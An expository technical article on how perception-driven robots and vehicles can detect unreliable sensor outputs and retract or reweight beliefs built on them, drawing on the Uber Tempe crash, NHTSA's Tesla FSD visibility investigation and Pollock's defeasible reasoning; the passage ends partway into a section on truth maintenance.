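# Retracting the outputs of learned perception systems when their reliability is questioned

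## Perception outputs, the beliefs built on them, and the ways to revise them

Robots, automated cars and monitoring systems act on the outputs of trained perception models. For example, a neural network processes a camera frame and returns "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, score 0.91", and downstream software slows the vehicle. Later the system may receive evidence that the output was less reliable than assumed, for example because fog had thickened, mud covered part of the lens, or someone had tampered with the sensor. By then the system has usually incorporated the output into a track, a map or a plan. One possible repair is *retraction*, which means withdrawing the output, and anything that depends on it alone, from the system's beliefs about the world.

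A *perception component* is a trained model that turns sensor data into a statement about the world, such as a detection, a label or a position. An *output* is one such statement, with its confidence score if it has one. The *source* of an output is the perception component together with its sensor. This definition groups the two because the software that receives a bad output often cannot determine whether a dirty lens or a weak model caused it. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) also groups them, and describes the pair only by its errors, mainly missed detections and measurement noise. A *stored belief* is what the system holds after it has combined outputs, such as a track, a map entry or a probability.

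### The path of one output

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. Perception components extract objects and distances from raw sensor data. The system merges these over time into an estimate of its own state and surroundings, chooses an action, and turns that choice into motor commands. These parts run in parallel at different speeds. On the book's example drone, object detection and tracking run at about 30 cycles a second, the 3D map at 2, the trajectory planner at 10 and the flight controller at 200. A *monitor* is a component that watches a source and signals when to doubt its outputs. If a monitor takes one second to detect a problem, the tracker will by then have processed about 30 frames, the planner will have produced 10 plans, and the controller will have sent 200 commands.

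In the Robot Operating System, which Gammelli and colleagues call the de facto standard, a program publishes its outputs to a named channel, and any number of other programs can subscribe to receive copies. Neither side needs information about the other. This makes robots easier to build but outputs harder to retract, because the detector has no list of the programs that received its output, and a cancelling message works only if each of them has code to act on it.

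*Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a drone tracker that uses a high-confidence detection in two ways when it matches an existing track. The tracker corrects the track's Kalman state, a running estimate of the object's position and motion, and stores a numerical description of the object's appearance in a memory where new entries eventually replace the oldest. The appearance description remains a separate entry until it is replaced, but the detected position is blended into an estimate that every later detection adjusts again. Both affect which later detections the tracker assigns to the track, so one false detection can cause it to assign correct ones to the wrong object.

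Maps can hold errors for longer. *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) deals with "ghost" objects, which earlier false detections have left in a robot's map. When an object should be detectable but no detection matches it, the method lowers the score of the object's points and eventually prunes them. It checks that the object should be detectable because an undetected object may be real but hidden or far away. If the robot never revisits a corridor, any ghosts there stay in the map.

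Some outputs feed other perception components. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a people tracker whose inputs are a camera image, the pedestrian bounding boxes from a separate classifier, and the tracker's own previous estimate. An error in a box therefore affects the tracker's current estimate, which is an input to its next one. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes how errors in detection, tracking and mapping then pass into the forecast of where other road users will go.

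A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how a perception system's labels affect a vehicle's predictions and actions. An Uber test vehicle that had been driving itself at about 44 mph had slowed to 39 mph when it struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, a laser ranging sensor, the system then labelled her "other" and "vehicle", switched several times between those two, and then changed to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. The software used these labels to predict her movement, expecting a vehicle in a travel lane to follow the lane and an unknown object to stay put. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path,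 so it repeatedly treated a pedestrian who was crossing steadily as a stationary object. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the system began a one-second suppression of emergency braking, during which the car travelled roughly 60 feet. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms.

The NTSB lists other failings, including an operator whose eyes were off the road, but the relabelling is the most relevant here. When the software changed an object's label, it also dropped the object's past positions, even though the sensors had measured those positions whatever the object was. Only the old label needed to be dropped, and Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a label changes. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of performance problems in driving software, found a similar loss of history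 with a different cause. When dropped frames left an obstacle undetected for more than a second, the tracker treated it as gone. The obstacle then reappeared with no history, so its predicted path was poor, and the car froze while it replanned repeatedly.

### Reliability, and an example with numbers

Later sections also use the following example. A camera detector watches the path ahead and either raises an alarm or stays silent. An obstacle is present with probability 0.10. The camera is degraded 5% of the time, whether or not an obstacle is there.

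| Detector | Share of the time | Alarm if an obstacle is present | Alarm if the path is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Recall* is the share of real obstacles for which the detector raises an alarm, which is 95% for the working camera. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common obstacles are, so it can't be calculated from the table alone. The working camera's precision is about 84% when 10% of scenes contain obstacles, but the same camera, unchanged, has a precision of about 32% on a road where 1% of scenes do. Moving it to such a road is a mild case of *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. If the images themselves change, as when a model trained on dry roads is used in snow, recall may fall as well. *Degraded sensing* is the state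 in which the sensor delivers less information than the perception component needs, as with the fogged lens.

*Reliability* means how often a source's outputs of a given kind are correct under given conditions. The definition has to include the conditions because, as Rabiee and Biswas stress, a component's errors vary with the sensor input and the robot's state. An average over a whole test set may therefore not describe any particular moment well.

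Most real detectors return a score instead of a bare alarm, and the system keeps whatever scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives the threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a detection is real with probability *p*, keeping it adds an expected 1 − *p* false alarms. Dropping it adds an expected *p* misses, which are as bad as λ*p* false alarms if one miss is as bad as λ false alarms. The system should therefore keep the detection when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep every detection that has at least a 10% chance of being real. Changing the threshold cannot recover every missed object, because between 11% and 18% of the objects in that study produced no detection at any threshold.

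The rule also needs *p* to be a real probability. A source is well *calibrated* when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 outputs scored 0.8 are correct. Raw scores are often far from calibrated. Heckman, Biggie and colleagues studied a model that labels objects in images and measured an average gap of 0.16 between stated confidence and actual frequency before they corrected the scores (*Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, 2026).

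Bayes' rule turns an output into a change of belief. Its odds form is the handiest here:

$$\frac{P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{clear}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{clear})}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{obstacle})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clear})}$$

The alarm affects the odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. For the working camera, this ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which raises the odds of an obstacle from 1:9 to about 5:1 (the 84% again). For the degraded camera, it is 0.50/0.50, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The degraded camera's alarm is therefore no evidence either way, though there may still be an obstacle. News of the degradation removes the alarm's support for an obstacle without supporting a clear path, so it is *undercutting* evidence. A good radar reading of an empty road would be *rebutting* evidence, because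 it would support a clear path.

### Five responses to doubt

If the system learns that the lens may have been fogged when the camera raised an alarm, the bluntest response is to **withdraw** the alarm and set the stored belief to what it would have been without it. This requires a *provenance record*, a log of which outputs contributed to a belief and by how much. Heckman and colleagues store each belief in a robot's map as two running counts, for and against, and log what each output added to them. To retract an output, they recompute the counts from the log without it. In the obstacle example, withdrawal gives the right answer if the camera was certainly degraded, but if it was only possibly degraded, withdrawal discards any evidence the alarm still provided.

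The system can instead **reweight** the output, keeping it but giving it less weight. This is common in state estimation, the running calculation of where a robot is and how it moves. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) notes that an estimator can discard or down-weight bad measurements only when it can judge their quality fairly reliably. Otherwise it uses them at full weight, and the estimate slowly deteriorates. Rabiee and Biswas try to supply that judgement with a second trained model that predicts the likely size of the first model's errors from the raw sensor data.

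A more thorough repair returns to the original outputs and **infers the past afresh** with a better model of the source. *A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction* (Mustaev, Galioto and colleagues, 2024) does this for navigation sensors. Its method keeps the corrupted data, runs several models of the sensor at once, and compares how well each accounts for the readings. This can work better than reweighting when a sensor has a large constant bias. All the readings are wrong, but they become informative again once the filter has estimated the bias, whereas giving them a lower weight would discard useful information. In the paper's examples, a balloon in the atmosphere and a shuttle on re-entry, the method recovered the true state despite significant bias, but the paper also identifies settings where it fails.

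The system can also **replace** the output with a corrected one. *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) describes learned rules that erase or change a model's results, and a switch that passes the input to another model when a check on the first model fails. A reason to doubt a result is enough to erase it, but changing it also requires a reason to accept the new answer. For example, doubt about the label "bicycle" does not by itself show that "pedestrian" is correct.

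Finally, the system can **keep the belief and change the action** by slowing down, leaving a wider margin, or looking again. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports that 89 detections, 9.1% of the total, had no usable confidence score. The paper's system kept them as obstacles with maximum uncertainty because dropping them would have removed real obstacles. Confidence was also a poor predictor of risk, accounting for about 9% of its variation from one decision cycle to the next, compared with 37% for distance to the nearest obstacle. The scenes never had more than two objects at a time, so the exact ratio may not hold on a busy street.

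The responses combine. A car can brake at once and sort out its map later.

### How far the doubt reaches, and when it arrives

Doubt may concern a single output, such as a "pedestrian" that was probably a reflection in a shop window. It may concern a class of outputs under one condition, such as every pedestrian label issued at night in rain. It may also concern the whole source, for example because the lens has cracked. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) represents doubt about one label separately from doubt about a class of labels. One kind of rule marks an error in a model's label for one object. A separate statement determines whether to accept that model's outputs of a class, and dropping it removes every "car" the model has reported, including the correct ones. Heckman and colleagues work at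 a middle scale, estimating reliability separately for each kind of claim and each context, with context including the model and its prompt version.

The scope of a retraction can be too narrow and leave bad outputs in place, or too wide and remove good ones. Retracting outputs also doesn't correct beliefs that the system formed because the camera detected nothing. The absence of an alarm is strong evidence of a clear path when the camera is working, but it is no evidence when the lens is fogged. A procedure that only retracts issued alarms leaves areas marked as clear on the basis of those missing detections. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit. It accepts only positive claims and leaves inference from missing detections to future work.

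Timing matters even more. If the doubt arises before the system has used an output, the system can reject or hold that output, and nothing else needs repair. Heckman and colleagues' system rejects a claim whenever a second perception channel contradicts it at that moment. On street scenes, 99.7% of the map elements that it then marked as cars were cars, compared with 43.9% with corrected scores alone. The 99.7% figure overstates the method's performance because the second channel was the same human annotation used to grade the map. With an ordinary trained segmentation model as the second channel, the figure was still 98.3%, so the gain for cars is real. The change did more harm for traffic signs, reducing the share of real signs that the map captured from 88% to 53%.

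Doubt that arrives after an output has been used is harder to act on. The same system's provenance record lets it subtract a single output exactly, but only if that output made a small change. If the output caused a large change and later outputs confirmed it, the system has to remove those later outputs too, and entries older than 1,000 steps have already been merged into a single sum. Heckman and colleagues define this procedure but report no test of it; their experiments measure refusal and calibration. Even with a complete record, retraction corrects only the stored beliefs. If the car has already braked for a false alarm, or kept driving when the lack of a detection was no evidence that the road was clear, the system has to choose its next action from the car's current position and speed.

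## How a system learns that its perception has become unreliable

The longer a system takes to detect that its camera has fogged, the more of its beliefs and actions depend on bad outputs. Some monitors check the sensor and its raw data, so they can flag a possible fault before anything uses the output. Others check the outputs themselves, and can flag a fault only once an output conflicts with another sensor, an earlier output or a prediction.

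### Evidence from the sensor and its data

The easiest evidence to get is a sensor self-test. Camera software can check whether frames are late, duplicated, or mostly black or saturated white. To find dirt on the lens, it can look for a blurred patch that stays in place while the rest of the scene moves.

A self-test can show that a camera's hardware works, but the camera may pass every test even when fog hides the scene. Self-tests are most useful where the system can fix the problem itself, for example by running the wipers, switching on the headlights or changing the exposure.

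Another kind of monitor scores how unfamiliar an input is. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then rebuild them. It rebuilds images badly when they differ from those in its training set, so the monitor measures the difference between the original image *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂*, such as ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², and raises an alarm when the difference is large. This method would suit a case that Rabiee and Biswas mention, in which a model trained only on outdoor scenes has to label an indoor one.

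Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, because perception can also fail on familiar inputs. Rabiee and Biswas separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the data. Scores for unfamiliar inputs address only epistemic uncertainty. If the training set contained plenty of fog, a foggy image is familiar and scores low, even if the fog hides a pedestrian 60 metres away. More training data would not help, because the image lacks the information needed to detect the pedestrian.

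A related method runs several versions of the perception model on the same input and measures how much their outputs differ. An ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but switches off random units on each run. These methods capture some of both kinds of uncertainty, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, which is a serious drawback for a large model on a moving robot. The versions also share their training data, so they can all produce the same wrong output.

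*Introspective perception* is the approach, mentioned in the previous section, of training a second, smaller model to predict the first one's errors. Earlier versions of the idea gave a yes-or-no forecast of failure and learned from failures that people had labelled. One of them also used the robot's location, since perception that failed in a place before may fail there again. Rabiee and Biswas instead predict a whole distribution of errors, and the robot produces its own training labels. They write the output of a perception component at time *t* as

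$$\hat{x}_t = x_t \oplus \delta x_t, \qquad \delta x_t \sim \phi(z_t, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the truth, $\delta x_t$ is the error, and ⊕ is addition suited to the quantity, such as a position with a heading. The error distribution $\phi$ depends on the current sensor data $z_t$ and on earlier estimates $y_{t-1}$ that the component takes as input. The second model learns from the robot's recorded errors to approximate $\phi$ by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions.

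To record an error in its perception, a robot needs a reference close to the truth. A better sensor can provide one. A fleet owner might fit lidar to a few robots, treat the difference between lidar depth and camera depth as the camera's error, train a model to predict that error, and install the model on every robot. The reference can also come from an algorithm that is too slow for live use and is run later on the logs. A robot can also use its own later estimates. After it has driven on and collected more views, it can usually estimate where it was five seconds ago better than it could at the time, so the difference between the two estimates serves as a sample of the original error.

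Rabiee and Biswas tested the method on real-robot data, both for estimating depth from a stereo camera and for building a map while locating the camera within it. They report that the predictors forecast errors with high accuracy and that using the forecasts significantly reduced errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. The second model needs a fixed amount of memory, whereas an ensemble needs more for each copy it contains.

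The self-made labels are only as accurate as the reference. If dust also blinds the lidar, the recorded "error" is the difference between two bad readings. Using later estimates as the reference fails in a similar way when a fault lasts the whole drive, because those estimates contain the same fault and the recorded error is too small. The predictor is also a trained model, so it too can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Rabiee and Biswas reduce this risk by collecting data wherever the robots work. They note that any change to the perception model requires retraining its predictor, though fine-tuning may be enough after a small update.

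### Evidence from the outputs

When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. At first this is rebutting evidence against a single output, but repeated disagreement becomes undercutting evidence against the source. The obstacle example from the previous section shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the camera raises an alarm, but a trustworthy radar shows that the path is clear. A degraded camera raises an alarm on a clear path 50% of the time and a working one 2% of the time, so this false alarm multiplies the odds of degradation by 25. The probability that the camera is degraded rises from 5% to 57%, and a second false alarm raises it to 97%. A single missed obstacle would raise it only from 5% to 34%, because working cameras miss 5% of obstacles.

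That calculation assumes that the degraded state lasts and that the two errors are otherwise independent. Two alarms from consecutive frames of the same puddle are not independent, so they should count roughly as one. The calculation also assumes that the radar is right. With only two sensors and no prior reason to trust one more, disagreement does not show which is at fault. A third sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons, so a second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would not help.

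Detections from a single source can also be inconsistent over time. Real objects do not double in size between frames or jump sideways, so a detection that does so is suspect. *CogSense* (Kwon, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle to monitor a camera that detects people and objects. Over a short window, the monitor checks whether an object keeps its identity, whether its bounding box changes size abruptly, and how far it strays from its expected path. It also measures the contrast and entropy (roughly, the amount of detail) of the image inside the box. The method uses detections labelled true or false to learn the range of each measurement in which most detections are true. The monitor flags a detection that falls outside these ranges by more than a set tolerance.

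The system then adjusts the image contrast and runs the detector again. On a set of difficult video clips, Kwon and colleagues counted 12.5% fewer false detections with this method than with unaltered video, and 34.75% fewer than with a standard contrast-enhancement method. The share of detections that were correct improved only slightly. These figures measure the whole cycle of flagging and adjusting, so we cannot tell from them how often the monitor's flags were correct.

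Consistency checks work well for errors that change from frame to frame, such as the changing labels in the Uber crash, but are poor at finding steady errors. A smear on the lens can produce the same false object in every frame, and a blinded detector that reports nothing also gives consistent output.

Trackers that use a Kalman filter allow a more exact test. Before each measurement arrives, the filter predicts it from the object's estimated position and motion. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the *innovation*:

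$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}^-$$

where $z$ is the measurement, $\hat{x}^-$ is the predicted state, and $H$ converts a state into the measurement it should produce. The expected spread of the innovation combines the uncertainty of the prediction, $P$, with the noise of the sensor, $R$:

$$S = HPH^{\top} + R, \qquad d^2 = \nu^{\top}S^{-1}\nu$$

If the filter's assumptions hold and the noise is Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. For a two-component ground position, $d^2$ exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time and 9.21 only 1% of the time. Suppose a detection lands 2 metres ahead of its predicted position and 0.5 metres to the left, and the errors in these directions are uncorrelated, with expected standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 metres. Then $d^2 = (2/0.8)^2 + (0.5/0.5)^2 = 7.25$, which is suspicious at the 5% level but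 not at the 1% level.

A large $d^2$ can have several causes, which the value alone does not distinguish. The camera may be failing, the pedestrian may have stopped suddenly, or the filter may be following a wrong estimate and rejecting the good measurements that would have corrected it.

Slow faults are harder to detect because the filter follows them. For example, a one-dimensional filter might model the object as stationary and move its estimate 20% of the way towards each new measurement. If σ is the standard deviation of the innovation in normal operation, and thickening fog shifts each reading by 0.1σ more than the last, the average innovation settles at only 0.5σ. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then fires on only about 8% of readings. After 50 readings, the filter's estimate is off by about 4.6σ.

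Testing the innovations together works much better. Innovations from a well-tuned filter should average zero, so a long run of small errors in one direction is suspicious even if no single error stands out. In this example, a test on the average of all 50 innovations would detect the drift about 90% of the time. At 30 frames a second, collecting those 50 readings takes 1.7 seconds.

The test also needs a measurement, so if glare causes the detector to miss a car altogether, there is no innovation to examine. A tracker that was already following the car can register that an expected detection is missing, but the filter has no record of a car that the detector never found.

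### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of degraded periods and in 1% of normal ones. The fraction of its alarms that are correct depends on how common degradation is, just as a detector's precision depends on how common obstacles are.

| Out of 100,000 periods | Degraded 5% of the time | Degraded 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded periods | 5,000 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 475 |
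| False alarms | 950 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 83% | 32% |

The same monitor's alarms are correct 83% of the time on a foggy coast and 32% of the time in a place where poor visibility is a tenth as common. If every alarm causes the system to discard its recent outputs, about two-thirds of the retractions in the clearer place remove outputs from a camera that was working normally. The monitor's silence is more reliable than its alarms. When it is silent, the chance of degradation is about 0.27% on the coast and 0.03% in the clearer place.

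The period over which a false-alarm rate is measured also matters. A monitor that checks 30 frames a second makes 108,000 checks an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. Requiring three would reduce the false-alarm rate to one in a million if errors in successive frames were independent, but the real improvement is smaller because successive frames show nearly the same scene. A low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next two. Each additional frame required also delays the warning.

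An overall accuracy figure can hide that delay. Suppose each fog bank lasts one minute and the monitor always raises its alarm three seconds after the car enters. It correctly marks 57 of every 60 seconds in fog, a score of 95%, but misses the start of every fog bank. At 30 metres a second, the car covers 90 metres before the alarm, and a human driver then needs time to look up and react. An evaluation should therefore report how long the monitor takes to detect each episode as well as the share of degraded time it marks.

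The average can also hide which periods the monitor misses. Suppose that 90% of degraded periods are mild and the monitor detects all of them, while the other 10% are severe enough to blind the detector and the monitor finds only half. The overall detection rate is again 95%, but all the missed periods are severe ones, which matter most.

The monitor and the detector are especially likely to fail together when they share a camera. Fog that hides the outline of a car may also hide the distant texture that the monitor uses to recognise fog. If both are neural networks trained on the same recordings, both have also seen few examples of rare conditions. It is then wrong to multiply their failure rates as though they were independent. Suppose the detector fails in 1% of periods. If the monitor misses 5% of those failures regardless of their cause, both fail together in 0.05% of periods. If every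 condition that makes the detector fail also makes the monitor fail, both fail together in 1% of periods, which is twenty times as often.

### The US investigation of Tesla's monitor

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a monitor of this kind failed in cars on public roads. The cars use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone and requires a supervising driver. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and then added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras are no longer working well enough and warn the driver.

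In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. At that stage, NHTSA described the problem as FSD's controls failing to react appropriately to poor visibility.

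On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect more specifically than before, as a failure of the monitor to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

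NHTSA's main factual finding is that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system again either detected no problem or alerted the driver too late to react. NHTSA says FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in each of these further crashes. The detector and its monitor had failed together. That would be expected if both depended on the same impaired images, but NHTSA has not published an analysis of the cause.

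NHTSA has not concluded that the cars are defective, but it wrote in March that the data "raise concerns" about both the original monitor and the updated one. The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the agency selected them for having ended badly and the case summaries don't include how often the monitor gave drivers good warning in fog. The count of failures may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

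Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the update would have made little difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

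Tesla says in its manuals and its communications with NHTSA that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times. On this view, the driver must watch the road even if a warning comes late. This has some merit, since a driver can see fog without help from the car. But a driver can't see whether the cameras still work well enough in it, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also quotes public statements that are hard to reconcile with the manuals, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate.

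Tesla also defends its choice of sensors. It said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of handling camera data, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that Tesla switched off radar because vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. A noisy sensor can make a combined estimate worse if the system gives it too much weight, but Musk's argument concerns radar's contribution to the position estimate. Radar could still help a monitor detect camera failure. Fog and glare affect radar far less than they affect a camera, so disagreement between the two would be evidence that the camera was failing.

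The information request, dated 2 July 2026, covers much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It must also provide the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in each version's training and test data.

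Other NHTSA questions concern false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to overlook. NHTSA asks for Tesla's reasons for the change and any studies behind it. The agency also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so caused the system to miss more real hazards.

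One request attracted press attention because it concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls the document particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed. Much of the other evidence may also stay private, because in March Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked parts of its data on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

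Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about unnecessary braking, because Tesla said it needed more time to collect the supporting studies. The chronology in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) lists no recall or other outcome of the visibility investigation since the March upgrade.

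## Withdrawing a conclusion because its source is in doubt

A monitor's alarm is evidence about a camera rather than the road, so a system that accepts the alarm still has to work out which of its beliefs about the road depended on that camera and which have other support. Philosophers and AI researchers developed logical methods for this long before today's perception models. In most of these methods, a system either holds a belief or doesn't, and it records its reasons.

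### Two ways to defeat a reason

If a box looks red, that is normally a good reason to believe it is red, but later discoveries can weaken that reason in two ways. The person who painted the box may say she painted it white, which is a reason to believe it isn't red. Or the observer may notice a red lamp shining on the box. The lamp makes the box's appearance an unreliable guide to its colour, but it gives no reason to believe the box isn't red, since a red box would also look red under it.

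The painter's word is rebutting evidence, and the lamp is undercutting evidence. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock calls both *defeaters* and says they are the only two kinds. His example of undercutting is a person who sees a red object through rose-coloured glasses.

The difference between evidence against a conclusion and doubt about its source matters most when the conclusion has more than one source. If a camera and a lidar both indicate an obstacle, evidence that no obstacle is there counts against both readings. Fog on the camera's lens is a reason to doubt only the camera, so the lidar reading supports the conclusion as strongly as before.

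### From a percept to a belief

Pollock built his theory into OSCAR, a program that reasons from what an agent perceives. The agent starts from a *percept*, which is the last stage of perception before any belief and has a content such as "there is an obstacle ahead". In a robot, the output of a perception component serves as the percept. The basic rule is that a percept with content *P* at time *t* is a *defeasible* reason to believe that *P* was true at *t*, meaning that it supports the belief until something defeats it.

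The date in the rule lets the agent hold beliefs about different times without false conflicts. Without it, "lane clear" at noon and "lane blocked" a minute later would defeat each other, although they may both be correct if a car pulled in between the two times.

The rule also makes the step from percept to belief an inference, which the agent can later withdraw. Pollock contrasts this with an agent whose percepts turn into beliefs automatically. Those beliefs aren't inferred from anything, so the agent can't correct them by reasoning. A robot that writes each detection straight into its map without recording its provenance has the same problem.

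OSCAR gives each reason a strength *r* between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a probability of (*r* + 1)/2, so a reason that is right half the time has strength 0 and one that is always right has strength 1. Suppose a camera's obstacle reports are normally right 95% of the time, which gives the perception rule a strength of 0.9. The agent then learns that the lens has fogged and that only 80% of such reports are right in fog. This knowledge is an undercutting defeater for the inference at its original strength, because 80% is below the 95% on which that strength is based.

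Pollock added a rule of *discounted perception* so that a modest loss of reliability would not remove a percept's support completely. Under this rule, a percept that is 80% reliable supports the belief with a strength of 2 × 0.80 − 1, or 0.6. At a reliability of 50% or lower, no support remains. If the agent also learns that the lens is scratched, and that reports through a scratched lens are right 70% of the time, it keeps only the weaker inference, with a strength of 0.4. Fog and scratches together may be worse than either alone, or may partly cancel out, so the agent does better with a reliability figure for the combination.

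The reliability defeater can wrongly discredit good reports unless its conditions are restricted. Take the condition "the lens is fogged, or the frame number ends in six zeros". Almost every frame that meets it is foggy, so the camera is unreliable under this condition. A clear frame numbered 3,000,000 also meets it, so the agent would doubt a good report for no reason. Pollock makes the same point with a person born in the first second of the twentieth century, who meets the condition "born in that second or wearing rose-coloured glasses". He restricts the rule to *projectible* conditions, those suitable for generalisation, but concedes that no generally accepted theory identifies them. In practice, an engineer has to choose conditions such as "at night in rain", or a program has to learn them from past errors.

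OSCAR stores each rule with its premises, conclusion and strength, and marks whether a premise is a percept or an earlier inference. Pollock tests the theory by checking whether it produces intuitively correct reasoning on concrete examples. Passing that test shows that the rules are precise enough to run, but not how they would perform on a robot's sensor logs, where someone would first have to measure the reliability figures.

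### When evidence does both, and when a defeater fails

Some evidence undercuts and rebuts a conclusion at once. Suppose a low sun both hides obstacles and casts shadows that look like obstacles. In this glare, the detector raises an alarm for 30% of obstacles and 60% of clear paths. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.5, so an alarm lowers the probability of an obstacle from 10% to about 5%. Learning about the glare therefore removes the alarm's support for an obstacle and makes the alarm weak evidence of a clear path.

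A logical system should record these effects separately, first withdrawing the alarm's support for an obstacle and then adding a new reason to conclude that the path is clear. If it records only the new reason, it will still accept all the camera's other outputs from the same glare.

Low base rates cause a subtler problem. With the fully degraded camera of the earlier example, the probability of an obstacle after an alarm is still 10%, so the path is 90% likely to be clear. Pollock accepts any probability above one half as a defeasible reason for belief, so OSCAR would have a reason of strength 0.8 to believe that the path is clear. That reason comes from the rarity of obstacles, not from the fog. But a 10% chance of hitting someone is too high to ignore, so a car shouldn't keep its speed just because it believes, in this sense, that the path is clear.

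A defeater can also be defeated. Suppose a monitor reports fog, the system withdraws its belief that there is an obstacle, and a technician then finds that the monitor misclassifies plain grey walls as fog. The original reason for the belief is good again, so the system should restore it. The system can do this only if it kept the original output when it withdrew the belief.

The restored belief is that an obstacle was ahead when the camera took the image. If the car has since travelled for four seconds at 15 metres a second, it has covered 60 metres, and the obstacle may now be behind it. The system therefore has to work out again what the belief implies about the present.

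### Truth maintenance

A large system needs a way to find every belief that a withdrawal affects. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a program for this, called a *truth maintenance system*. It works alongside a problem solver, records the reasons for the solver's conclusions, and tracks which conclusions still have support.

Each statement is a *node*, and each recorded reason for it is a *justification*. A node is *in* when it has a valid justification and *out* when it has none. The usual justification contains two lists of other nodes, and it is valid when every node on the first list is in and every node on the second is out.

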